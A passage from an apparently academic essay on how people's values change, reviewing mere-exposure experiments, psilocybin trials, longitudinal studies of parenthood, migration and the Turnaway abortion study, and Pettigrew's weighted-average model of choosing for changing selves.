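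The claim that nobody can know what parenthood is like beforehand is harder to test. Researchers could ask childless people to predict how they would rate life as a parent, then ask them again after they had children. But an accurate prediction would not show that they had known what parenthood was like, just as Mary can be confident that she will enjoy the Mystery Closet without knowing what is inside. If some of them had known, Paul could say, as she did to Harman, that parenthood was not epistemically transformative for them. The study could therefore show at most that parenthood is epistemically transformative for fewer people than she supposes.

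The same study would be a better test of Paul's claim that prospective parents have no rational basis for assigning a value to life with a child. If people who consulted parents similar to themselves predicted their own later ratings well, that claim would be hard to defend. But a better forecast would not help the happily child-free woman in Paul's talk, because she already accepts the forecast she has.

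## Experiments that try to change what people value

Levitt used a coin toss to push people into changing their lives, but afterwards he asked them only how happy and satisfied they were. Other researchers have tried to change what people like or care about by showing them paintings, arousing their interest in a subject or giving them psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Most of them measure the result by asking participants for a rating.

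A person's rating of an activity can rise for several reasons. Suppose a man agrees to attend choral evensong every week for a month, and his rating of it rises from 4 to 7 out of 10. He may have found that it helps him sleep, which is a new belief about a means. He may always have liked choral music a little and now like it more. Or he may now care about evensong for its own sake, which he never did before. Offering him another sleep aid would test the first explanation, but the other two are harder to tell apart, because the answer depends on what his original 4 meant.

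### Growing used to things

In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that people come to view something more favourably when they encounter it repeatedly, which is now called the mere exposure effect. He reports that American high-school students tended to prefer the vegetables that farmers grew in the largest quantities. For seven vegetables, the rank correlation between the students' ratings and farm production was 0.96. This doesn't show that exposure caused the preferences, because farmers may grow more of the vegetables that people already like. Zajonc raises the same possibility about roses.

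To find out which way the effect runs, Zajonc had 72 people practise pronouncing made-up "Turkish" words. Each person saw some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, and he varied which words appeared often so that no word had an advantage. He then told them that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good each word's meaning was. They guessed better meanings for the words they had seen more often. In this experiment he did not ask whether they liked the words, so what changed was closer to a belief than to a preference.

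Later researchers measured liking directly and found limits to the effect. According to *Headlines win elections*, about ten exposures reliably produce the effect, but for some things it can reverse, especially after thirty or more. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (2015), Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours but not for unpleasant or very pleasant ones. If this holds more widely, repetition alone will do little to make people like something they start out disliking.

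### Impressionists and the Painter of Light

The psychologist James Cutting tested the effect on Impressionist paintings. He counted how often 132 pictures appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries, then showed students pairs of similar pictures by the same artist. The students tended to prefer the picture that appeared in more books, although they recognized fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures. Children aged six to nine, who had had less time to come across the pictures, showed no such preference.

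Books may reproduce the better paintings more often, so Cutting also varied how often students saw each picture. At the start of 21 lectures he showed another class a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term the students saw the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the other one once. When asked to choose, 12 to 84 days after seeing the pictures, they preferred the more reproduced one 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent in an earlier class without these showings. The showings therefore shifted about nine choices in a hundred.

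The students' preferences changed even though the paintings were no better than before. But all the paintings were by accomplished painters, so the students might have grown used to them, or the extra showings might have helped the students see what was good about them. The difference matters for Jane in her music class. If repetition makes people like anything at all, a term of advertising jingles might have worked as well for her as Schubert. But she may be learning something about music if repetition works only on things that are good.

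*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tried to separate these explanations by including bad paintings. The bad paintings were by the American Thomas Kinkade, whom one critic accused of a "kitsch crime against aesthetics", and the good ones were lesser-known landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some of the paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes, then rated how much they liked each of the 60 on a 10-point scale. A control group saw the paintings only when rating them. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a critical discussion of the experiment, gives the average ratings.

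| Painter | Control group | Students who had seen the paintings in class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinkade (48 paintings) | 5.80 | 4.92 | −0.88 |
| Millais (12 paintings) | 5.22 | 5.67 | +0.45 |

Meskin compares the Kinkade paintings to a badly made pint of ale, whose faults may not be obvious at the first sip. On this view, the students liked the paintings less because they had begun to notice the garish colours and hackneyed scenes. If so, they learned what the paintings were worth by looking at them, and mere familiarity could not explain why their liking fell.

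The results are too weak to support this interpretation. The University of Leeds press release, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, says that students liked the Millais paintings more after exposure, but the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant difference between the effects of exposure on good and bad paintings. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* also objects that the researchers assumed the Kinkades were bad, even though the control group preferred them. This objection is less damaging, because if looking longer corrects mistaken first impressions, people should prefer the worse paintings at first.

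Boredom is a more serious rival explanation. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a theory that repetition first reassures people and then bores them, and that simple things bore them sooner. Kinkade's cottages may have bored the students just because the paintings are quicker to take in. Researchers could test this by asking the students again a year later. Students who were bored should like the paintings more after the break, but students who had noticed that the colours are garish should not.

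In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting accepts that exposure might work differently on bad art, but says that one bad painter cannot represent all bad art. An experiment would need at least two good and two bad painters from the same period, with similar results within each pair. For a follow-up, Meskin and his colleagues considered Armen Eloyan, whose work critics had called juvenile. They dropped him because they came to like his paintings, and took this as a sign that the paintings were not bad. But if they exclude painters whose work people come to like, they can't use the remaining painters to show that people never come to like bad art.

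### One picture or a whole art

Someone who comes to love music loves more than the pieces she heard in class. In *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, the philosopher Bence Nanay points out that experiments on exposure to art have tested only whether people come to like the pictures they saw. He finds it more interesting that seeing many early Impressionist paintings might make people like other such paintings they have never seen. Cutting cites some evidence of this from simpler materials. After repeatedly seeing certain Chinese characters or polygons, people also liked new ones of the same type more, though the effect was smaller.

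Nanay also notes that Cutting's students usually gave their answers in under a second. The philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours in front of a painting before judging it. A first reaction is probably some guide to a considered judgement, but it is weak evidence of whether a person would cross a city to see the picture again.

What people do during exposure also seems to matter. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, repeated faces became more pleasant only when people were aware of seeing them. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments in which liking rose more when people mentally rehearsed the items. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, people who repeatedly evaluated difficult portraits came to like them more, whereas 24 people who were merely shown the portraits again did not. Practice and attention may therefore explain part of the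 change in Jane's case that Zajonc's theory attributes to repetition. They don't guarantee that she is learning, since a person can also rehearse a nonsense word and come to like it.

Other people's opinions can also change what someone chooses. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* describes an online experiment in which over 14,000 people could listen to unknown songs and download them. Some saw how often others had downloaded each song, and among them the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less popular. A listener who follows the crowd may have wanted to hear good songs all along and only changed her belief about which ones are worth trying.

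### From a spark to a settled interest

Educational psychologists study whether people return to a subject when nobody makes them. In *The Four-Phase Model of Interest Development* (2006), Suzanne Hidi and K. Ann Renninger describe how such an interest can develop. Something surprising or personally relevant first triggers a brief interest. A good teacher or an absorbing project may then maintain it. In the third phase, the student begins to seek the subject out and ask her own questions, and in the fourth, her interest is settled enough to survive frustration. Without support, an interest can stall at any phase or fade.

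The model synthesizes earlier research and does not come from a single experiment. It describes Jane's progress well, and it gives researchers better things to measure than a rating, such as whether she keeps listening after the class ends. But returning to a subject doesn't show that someone has come to value it for its own sake. A retired accountant may study chess every night and persist through long losing streaks only because he wants to beat his brother.

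In an experiment published in 2009, Chris Hulleman and Judith Harackiewicz tried to increase high-school students' interest in science. During a semester, 262 students wrote short essays, some about how the material was relevant to their lives and others summarizing it. Among students who had expected to do badly, those who wrote about relevance ended the semester with more interest and better grades than those who wrote summaries. The relevance essays gave them reasons to see science as useful for things they already cared about. Some may have gone on to enjoy it for its own sake, as Mill and Allport would predict, but a rating of interest does not distinguish these students from those who only came to see science as a better means to their existing goals.

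*Implicit Theories of Interest* (2018), by Paul O'Keefe, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton, reports five studies, with 470 participants in total, of what people believe about interests. Some people think that interests already exist in a person and have to be found, while others think that a person develops them. Those who believed that interests are found were less drawn to articles outside their existing ones. In the last study, the researchers gave people an article supporting one of the two beliefs, then showed them an entertaining video about black holes. Most found the topic fascinating. After they read a difficult scientific article about it, interest fell more among those who had read that interests are found.

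The researchers altered a belief and measured the change within a single session, but that belief could still affect which ends people acquire. A beginner who thinks interests are found is more likely to treat her boredom as Millgram's Pat treated her misery at waiting tables, and give up.

The same three psychologists and a colleague, E. J. Horberg, followed this up in 2023 with a field experiment on liberal arts undergraduates. A short exercise teaching that interests can be developed increased the students' interest in their mathematics and science courses. The experiment extends the earlier work from the laboratory to real courses, but it is not an independent replication because three of the four researchers were the same.

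### Psilocybin and sudden change

Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave a high dose of psilocybin to 36 adults who had never taken a hallucinogen. In a separate session, they gave the same adults methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. Most participants did not know which drug they would get first. Two months after the psilocybin session, 67 per cent rated it the most meaningful experience of their lives or among the top five, according to *Psilocybin can occasion mystical-type experiences* (2006). At a 14-month follow-up, 58 per cent still placed it in the top five.

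A meaningful experience need not give anyone a new final end. A woman may count her father's funeral among the most meaningful days of her life and still care about the same things afterwards. All the volunteers already took part in religious or spiritual activities at least occasionally, so someone who leaves a session more devoted to prayer may be strengthening an old commitment. Friends and relatives interviewed by the researchers reported small positive changes in the volunteers' attitudes and behaviour. These reports are better evidence of lasting change than the volunteers' own ratings of the session.

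In 2018 Griffiths and colleagues published a trial with a different control. They randomly assigned 75 people to three groups, all of which took up meditation and other spiritual practices. One group received a dose of psilocybin too small to have much effect, and the other two received high doses with different amounts of support for their practice. Six months later, the high-dose groups reported larger gains in gratitude, forgiveness, closeness to others and a sense of purpose in life. These outcomes are closer to values than a ranking of memorable experiences is. But most people already care at least somewhat about gratitude and their friends, so a higher score probably means that they care more than before or live up better to what they already cared about.

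A 2025 trial by the Johns Hopkins group shows the same difficulty. The researchers gave psilocybin to clergy from several religions, some immediately and others after six months. Those who had already taken it reported greater changes in their religious practice and attitudes than those still waiting. Sixteen months after their sessions, 96 per cent of the participants ranked at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives. Clergy have usually organized their lives around religion already, so a trial on people with no interest in religion would be a better test of whether the drug can create that interest.

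Other studies look at beliefs. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Christopher Timmermann and colleagues report that people who took psychedelics moved away from the view that everything is physical, and that most of the changes lasted at least six months. Data from a separate clinical trial of psilocybin suggested a similar shift. But in a 2023 study, Sandeep Nayak and colleagues followed people who planned to take psilocybin on their own, and found that they became more willing to attribute minds to other things, but that atheists did not generally become believers. If a gardener's only final end has always been to avoid hurting conscious things, coming to believe that plants are conscious could change how she treats them without changing that end.

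Blinding is difficult in all this research because people can usually tell whether they have had a strong hallucinogen. In a 2022 trial of psilocybin for alcohol dependence that used an antihistamine as the comparison, participants guessed correctly which drug they had taken in more than 90 per cent of first sessions. Volunteers who hoped for a profound experience may rate it highly because they know they received the hallucinogen, while those in the control group know they did not. Expectation alone can also make people feel effects. In *Tripping on Nothing*, Jay Olson and colleagues (2020) gave 33 students a placebo described as a drug like psilocybin, in a room with music, coloured lights and people acting out its effects. Sixty-one per cent of the students reported feeling some effect.

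A waiting list, as in the clergy trial, does not address this problem. The very low dose in the 2018 trial helps only if people cannot tell how much they have taken.

Volunteers' expectations cast more doubt on whether psilocybin caused a change than on whether a change occurred. Suppose a volunteer is convinced that the session will make her more spiritual, starts meditating the next morning because of that belief, and two years later meditates for its own sake. She would have acquired a new final end even if the drug contributed nothing.

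## Studies that follow people's values before and after life events

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to have a child or emigrate, so they study how such events change people by questioning the same people before and after, ideally alongside others who did not go through the event.

Studies need to record people's values before a life event, because people asked afterwards tend to remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported an experiment in which a group discussion changed high-school students' opinions about busing pupils to integrate schools. The students then misremembered their original opinions as similar to their new ones. A father who says he always wanted a family may be misremembering in the same way.

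Comparing parents with childless people at a single time is misleading too, because the two groups may have differed before the parents had children. *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals* (Ellwood, 2021) describes a study that followed people's life goals across the birth of a first child. The goals stayed fairly stable. Mothers cared less about status than women without children, but this was already true before they gave birth.

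### How stable values are

Many of these studies use questionnaires based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten broad values, including power, achievement, benevolence and self-direction (thinking and acting independently). Schwartz groups security, conformity and tradition as "conservation" values. In one version of the questionnaire, people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives, on a scale that goes up to 7.

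Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose a woman rates benevolence 4, achievement 5 and tradition 3 before she has a child, and afterwards changes only benevolence, to 7. Her average rises from 4 to 5, so her adjusted score for achievement falls from 1 to 0, although she rates achievement exactly as before. A lower adjusted score therefore means that a value has become less important relative to the person's other values, but not necessarily that the person cares less about it.

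In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues questioned 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else, so these people's values were fairly stable at an age when many finish studying, move and marry. On average, though, conservation values became more important to the group and achievement less important.

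### First-time parents

Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues published a study of new parents' values in 2018. *Exploring the roles of human values and self-discrepancies in postnatal depression* (Smith, 2023) reports that the mothers gave more importance to conservation values after the birth, but the fathers did not. The fathers were getting older too, so age alone is a less likely explanation for the mothers' change, even though conservation values also rose in Vecchione's general sample of young adults.

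Studies of narrower attitudes find that some parents change much more than others. In British panel data, women's views about the roles of men and women became more traditional after a first birth, while men's on average did not. But both men and women who had held progressive views beforehand became more traditional, while those who were already conservative hardly changed. Dolan (2025), in *Parenthood linked to shifts in gender ideology, study finds*, reports that women's views shifted further when their husbands already held traditional views and earned more of the household income. *Attitudes to work and parenthood* found that starting a family moved young Swedish adults' attitudes to parenthood and to work in opposite directions. Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley, in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, found no significant change in New Zealanders' environmental attitudes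 after a birth.

None of these questionnaires measures the most obvious change, the parent's new love for a particular child. A woman who has always put her family first might give the same answers before and after her daughter's birth, yet she would now love her daughter for her own sake, a final end she didn't have before. Her answers can't show whether she gained this new end or always had a broader one, such as family life, because they would be the same in either case.

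### Choosing a life that fits

People who enter a new kind of life may hold suitable values because they chose it for that reason, or because it changed them. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, tried to separate these explanations in three groups. They compared each group's values with other people's near the start, then questioned the same group again later. The percentages below show how much of the variation in the relevant values went with belonging to one group rather than the other. (The paper labels these figures "d", which usually stands for a different measure.)

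| Transition | People followed | Difference near the start | Later change in the relevant values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police training in England | 39 | 7% (compared with the British public) | None detected after nine months |
| Psychology or business degree | 196 | 20% (between the two subjects) | None detected over two years |
| Migration from Poland to Britain | 151 | 28% (compared with people in Poland) | Clear change over 18 months |

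In their second week of training, before they had worked with experienced officers, police recruits already valued conformity and power more than the public did, and self-direction less. Psychology students valued benevolence more than business students did, and power less. To check that the students' values hadn't changed in their first few weeks at university, Bardi and colleagues also questioned people who planned to start one of the two subjects 8 to 11 months later. The prospective psychology and business students differed by just as much.

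The Polish migrants also differed from people at home soon after they arrived, but their values kept changing. The gap between their overall values and those of people in Britain fell from 31 to 16 per cent. Their average score for self-direction rose by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), and their average score for power rose by about a quarter of one. Their self-direction score started near the British average and ended above it, so they were not simply adopting British values. Bardi and colleagues suggest that the migrants may have come to value independence more because they had more opportunity to exercise it.

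Bardi and colleagues conclude that values change mainly when many parts of life change at once. A police officer who likes to think for herself can still do so in her spare time, but a migrant has a new job, language and circle of friends. The police study is too small to support this conclusion. The researchers calculated that a sample of about that size could reliably detect a change of half a standard deviation, which is larger than either change among the migrants. The migration study began with 418 people, but the analysis covers only those who stayed in Britain and answered all three surveys. Migrants whose values did not come to suit life in Britain may have been more likely to go home and so drop out of the analysis.

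People who choose lives that suit their present values act as the fixed-goal model predicts. Bardi and colleagues recommend also studying transitions that people did not choose.

### Women denied an abortion

Researchers for the Turnaway Study recruited nearly 1,000 women at 30 American abortion clinics and interviewed them every six months for five years. Some had come just before the clinic's time limit and had an abortion. The clinics turned away others who came just after it, and most of those women gave birth. The two groups were essentially alike at the start, according to *Social Scientists' Review of Evidence on the Effects of Abortion* (2023), a brief by ANSIRH, the University of California research programme that ran the study. Later differences between them are therefore probably due to whether they had the abortion.

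*Emotions over five years after denial of abortion in the United States* (Rocca, Moseson and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 161 women who had been denied an abortion. Interviewers repeatedly asked the women whether they still wished they could have had it.

| When they were asked | "Yes" or "don't know" |
|---|---|
| One week after the denial | 65% (59% "yes") |
| First interview after the birth | 12% (11% "yes") |
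| Around the child's first birthday | 7% |
| Five years after the denial | 4% |

Snyder (2024), who directs an anti-abortion organization, quotes these figures and complains that the researchers rarely publicize them. If the same women answered every time, at least 61 per cent changed their answer. Some had been ambivalent from the start. The Guttmacher Institute reports that a week after being turned away, 50 per cent of women felt regret and 49 per cent felt relief.

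Many of the women seem to have gained a new final end. In interviews, some said they saw the denial differently because they had bonded with their child, and one could no longer understand how she had considered an abortion. But the women's feelings had already become more positive during pregnancy, so the change did not depend entirely on meeting the baby. Some may have been adjusting their wishes to what was still possible. *The effect of abortion on having and achieving aspirational one-year plans* supports this suggestion. Soon after the denial, women often included the coming child in their plans for the year, and they were less likely than women who had had an abortion to have work goals.

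Their moral or political views may also have changed. Woodruff, Gould and colleagues followed 812 women in the study for *Attitudes toward abortion after receiving vs. being denied an abortion* (2018). ANSIRH reports that, years later, women who had been denied an abortion were less likely to support a legal right to abortion than those who had received one.

The meaning of the interviewers' question also changed. A week after the denial, it was about a pregnancy, but five years later, a woman who said yes would have been wishing away a child she knew. She could answer differently without changing her mind about the best time to have children. *Access to abortion and subsequent fertility preferences and reproductive outcomes in Nepal* found that women who received abortions were more open to pregnancy over the next few years than women who were denied them and gave birth. Some had probably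 wanted to delay having a child rather than avoid it. Suppose a woman of 22 is denied an abortion and has a son, and at 27 she is devoted to him. If she had had the abortion, she might have had a daughter at 28, when she had more money and a better partner, and loved her just as much. She can't miss that daughter, because the daughter never existed.

### Why their later approval does not show that the denial was good for them

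Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, discusses a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl reasons that she would love the child and be glad she had him, so she should have him now. She is probably right about how she would feel, but if she waits, she will be glad she had the later child. The same reasoning would therefore support both having a baby now and waiting.

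The Turnaway Study found this pattern in real women. At every interview over five years, about 95 per cent of the women who had an abortion said it had been the right decision. If later approval showed that an outcome was best, then having an abortion and being denied one would both have been best for women in similar positions.

Harman considers a principle that might rescue this kind of reasoning. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer it later and will be no worse placed to judge it then. A woman who loves her five-year-old is being reasonable, and she knows far more about motherhood than she did at the clinic. But her preference now rests largely on her attachment to him, which she didn't have at the clinic. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman adds that a mother can reasonably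 be glad about her son even when she would have had a better life without him.

The women's answers also leave out much of what happened to them. Diana Greene Foster, who led the study, writes in *How Being Denied an Abortion Affects Women*, a page of letters to the New York Times, that women who carried unwanted pregnancies to term had worse physical health for years and were more likely to be poor. Two of them died from childbirth, so they could not be asked five years later whether they still wished they had had the abortion. Snyder replies that many of the financial differences had shrunk or disappeared by the end of the study.

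The economist Bryan Caplan makes a stronger argument in *Interpreting the Turnaway Study Correctly*, published on Bet On It. In the long run, women who had been denied an abortion were as satisfied with their lives as those who had received one. Caplan thinks satisfaction already reflects any lasting poverty or ill health, so the rewards of having the child must have made up for them. This would follow if satisfaction measured everything that matters to a person and both groups used the scale in the same way. But a woman who has given up hope of going to university may judge her life by a lower standard and rate it as highly as before. Even if Caplan is right, the two groups were equally satisfied, so being denied an abortion was no better for the women than having the one they had asked for.

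Snyder is right that people should be equally cautious about both groups. The fact that 95 per cent approved of their abortions does not by itself show that abortion was better for them, either. Comparisons of health, income and opportunities are better evidence, though people still have to decide how much each matters.

### Parents who regret having children

Surveys of parents in general find more regret than the Turnaway Study did. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 7 per cent of American parents aged 45 or over said that they would have no children if they could start again. In a 2021 YouGov poll, 8 per cent of British parents said they regretted having children. In research published the same year, the psychologist Konrad Piotrowski estimated that 13.6 per cent of parents in one Polish sample and 10.7 per cent in another felt this regret.

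Women who had sought an abortion are unlikely to regret their children less than other parents do, so the results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. A mother who says she would remain childless if she had her life again may not wish that she had aborted her son. People may also admit more in an anonymous survey than to an interviewer.

The sociologist Orna Donath interviewed 23 Israeli women who regretted becoming mothers, and many insisted that they loved their children. They had acquired a new final end but still thought they would have been better off without the life that came with it. Ullmann-Margalit's boring father approved of what he had become, but people can also come to care about something new and not be glad they did.

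### People who become disabled

In a 1994 study, Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency medical staff to imagine surviving a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, but 92 per cent of actual survivors said they were. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. They averaged 2.96, which was below the control group's 3.82 but above the midpoint of the scale.

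Brickman's study did not measure anyone's happiness before the accident, though it is often cited as evidence that people get used to almost anything. Richard Lucas had earlier ratings from large German and British panels, and reported in 2007 that life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations when people developed a long-term disability, and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, also using British data, estimated in 2008 that people regained 30 to 50 per cent of the well-being they had lost. Outsiders are therefore too pessimistic about life with a disability, but many people who become disabled suffer a lasting loss of well-being.

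Like the happiness ratings in Levitt's study, these ratings do not show whether a person's ends have changed. A keen cyclist who loses the use of her legs may be happier than she expected because handcycling gives her the speed and fresh air she always loved, or because she has come to care about painting instead.

Some people who grew up deaf are glad that nobody cured them. Harman thinks their gladness is reasonable, because deafness has shaped who they are, but that it doesn't show they would have been worse off if they could hear. Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* quotes the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who sees no inconsistency in people being glad of their own disability and choosing that their children not have it. Parents' approval of parenthood needs the same scrutiny. Anyone who dismisses a disabled person's contentment as making the best of things, but accepts a parent's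 at face value, must already have decided which of the two lives is better.

### Predicting the average and predicting one person

The measured changes in general values are mostly modest, and when the average change is this small, many people change in the opposite direction. Suppose new mothers come to rate security 0.3 points higher on average, and individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. About 38 per cent of the mothers would then value security less than before. A woman who knew only the average could expect her rating to rise, but she shouldn't be very confident.

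An average can also stay the same while individuals change a great deal. The police recruits showed no significant average change in how much they valued security, but the correlation between their scores at the start and nine months later was only 0.12, so a recruit's first score barely predicted the second. Measurement error probably explains part of the low correlation. Bardi and colleagues suggest that police work affects people in opposite ways, since officers protect public safety but put their own at risk.

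A prospective mother can better predict how her values will change by looking at people like herself. If she has progressive views and a traditional husband who earns most of their income, she has more reason than most to expect her views on gender roles to shift. But she will have fewer women to learn from if she looks only at those who closely match her, and she may not know which traits matter, as Moss warned about childbirth.

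Her love for her child is much easier to predict. By the Turnaway Study's measure, 91 per cent of women who gave birth after being denied an abortion bonded normally with the child, compared with 97 per cent of women who had an abortion and later had another child. Someone who knew these results could tell a woman leaving the clinic that she would very probably love this child and stop wishing she had had the abortion, but not whether she would finish her degree or still want to.

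## Formal models in which the agent's values change

A woman may predict accurately how having a child would change her values and still not know whether to have one, because she then has two sets of values to consider, her current ones and the ones she would have as a parent. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes a way to combine them. In the preface, he describes struggling for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child, and watching friends become parents and start to value time with their child above time with their friends.

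### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a series of selves, each with its own utilities. When the person makes a decision, she gives each self a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For every way her life might go, she multiplies each self's utility for that life by the self's weight and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the highest expected total.

Suppose a woman values a life with a child at 2 and a life without one at 6. If she had a child, she would come to value life with the child at 9. If she didn't, her values would stay as they are. Ignoring her past selves, let *w* be the weight she gives her present self and 1 − *w* the weight she gives her later self.

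- Having the child scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), which is 9 − 7*w*.
- Remaining childless scores 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*), which is 6 whatever *w* is.

Having the child scores higher than remaining childless if 9 − 7*w* is more than 6, so *w*, the weight she gives her present self, must be less than 3/7, or about 0.43. If she gives both selves equal weight, she should remain childless, by 6 to 5.5. If she gives her present self a weight of one third, she should have the child, by about 6.7 to 6.

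This is the formula Zimmerman and Ullman used for their puppies and electric shocks, with *w* in place of α, and the fixed-goal model again corresponds to a value of 1. But they were describing what people choose, whereas Pettigrew asks what people ought to choose.

The woman can also allow for doubt about how she will change. If there is a 20 per cent chance that she would still value life with a child at only 2, her later self's expected utility falls to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. Having the child then scores 7.6 − 5.6*w*, which makes it the better choice only if *w* is below 2/7. If she gives her present self a weight of one third, she should in this case remain childless.

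The agent takes these probabilities from her present beliefs, without averaging in the beliefs of her other selves. Pettigrew defends this by comparing her to someone choosing on behalf of a group. The group could complain if that person relied only on her own desires, but not if she relied on her own well-informed beliefs, because everyone in the group wants true beliefs and hers are her best attempt at them.

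The argument for using averages also starts from groups. Three friends value going to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and playing darts at 6, 9 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts can't be right, because raising the figure for darts to 4 would bring it closer to all three friends. Pettigrew argues that any compromise other than a weighted average has this defect, given some assumptions about how to measure the distance between sets of values. But giving one friend all the weight also avoids the defect, so the argument cannot persuade someone who thinks that only her present self should count.

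### Where the weights come from

Giving more weight to the present self can favour change. Cheragh, one of Pettigrew's characters, has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. She can't decide by asking which choice she will later be glad of, since she will regret either one. Suppose she values writing the novel at 6 now but would value having written it at 2, and that not writing it is worth 4 to her throughout. If her present self gets weight *w* and her future self gets the rest, writing scores 2 + 4*w* and not writing scores 4, so she should write the novel if *w* is more than half.

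The decision therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to set them, including whether past selves should count and whether a person may discount distant future ones. The original difficulty can return here, because the woman's present self might think that *w* should be 0.9, while the parent she would become might think it should be 0.1. She could average the two answers, but then she would need a weight for each.

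Giving more weight to the self who is choosing also leads people to reverse their plans. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The case resembles Parfit's young Russian. Suppose giving to charity is worth 8 to Fernando now and 3 when he retires, while providing for his children is worth 4 now and 6 then. He always gives 0.7 of the weight to the self who is choosing.

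| When he chooses | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 |
| At retirement | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4 |

Fernando will sign today and would pay to get out of the agreement later. Pettigrew argues that someone who can be exploited in this way need not be irrational. Fernando could avoid the problem by weighting both selves equally at both dates, and charity would then win each time, by 5.5 to 5. But then he would have an overall standard that never changed, even though his values did. That standard is close to a fixed goal, except that it is an average that none of his selves need share.

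The result can also depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. Suppose the woman's child is equally likely to be quiet or lively, and that she would come to value whichever kind she had at 9 and the other kind at 1. If she lists the outcome only as "having a child" and averages over the two kinds, her later self's utility is 5. With a weight of one third on her present self, having a child scores 4 and she should remain childless. But if she evaluates each kind of child using the values she would have after having that child, the later utility is 9 either way, and she should have the child. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves will care about. This seems right in principle, though a woman who has never been a parent may not know what she would come to care about.

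### Putting two selves on one scale

If we halve all the parent's utilities in the first calculation, her life with the child is worth 4.5 instead of 9. Having the child then scores at most 4.5, which is less than 6, so she should remain childless whatever weight she gives her later self. But only the units of the parent's utilities have changed, and they are as arbitrary as they were for the music student.

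Pettigrew compares this to working out the Earth's average temperature from readings in Celsius for one hemisphere and Fahrenheit for the other. Each set of readings is fine, but the average is meaningless. R. A. Briggs had raised the problem in 2015 for a single person's selves, and economists have long faced a version of it when they compare different people.

One of their solutions is to give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and is assigned 0, which raises the utility of everything between it and his best outcome, including a lemon ice cream. But he doesn't value the ice cream any more than he did before.

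The economist John Harsanyi proposed that we imagine being each of the people concerned and ask whose situation we would rather be in. The woman would have to judge whether it is worse to be herself, losing her job, or to be a mother whose child has lost a job. If Paul is right about parenthood, she can't make this comparison, even though parenthood is just the sort of case in which she needs to make it.

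She might look instead for things whose value to her will not change. Pettigrew tests this idea on Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job as a conservation officer, and who expects police work to make her value conformity more. (The English recruits showed no such change, but the example only requires Aneri to expect one.) Even if she says as a police officer that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much as ever, she now values eating either one more, because she does so as a police officer and has come to value that life more. Only the gap in value between the two flavours has stayed the same, which gives her scales before and after the change a common unit but not a common zero.

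Where we set the zero matters because some of a person's later selves will exist only if she makes a particular choice. If we subtract 5 from all the parent's utilities, her life with the child is worth 4, so having the child can never beat 6. The subtraction affects only that option because the parent exists only if the woman has the child. If the same later self would exist whatever she chose, both options would lose 5 and the subtraction would make no difference.

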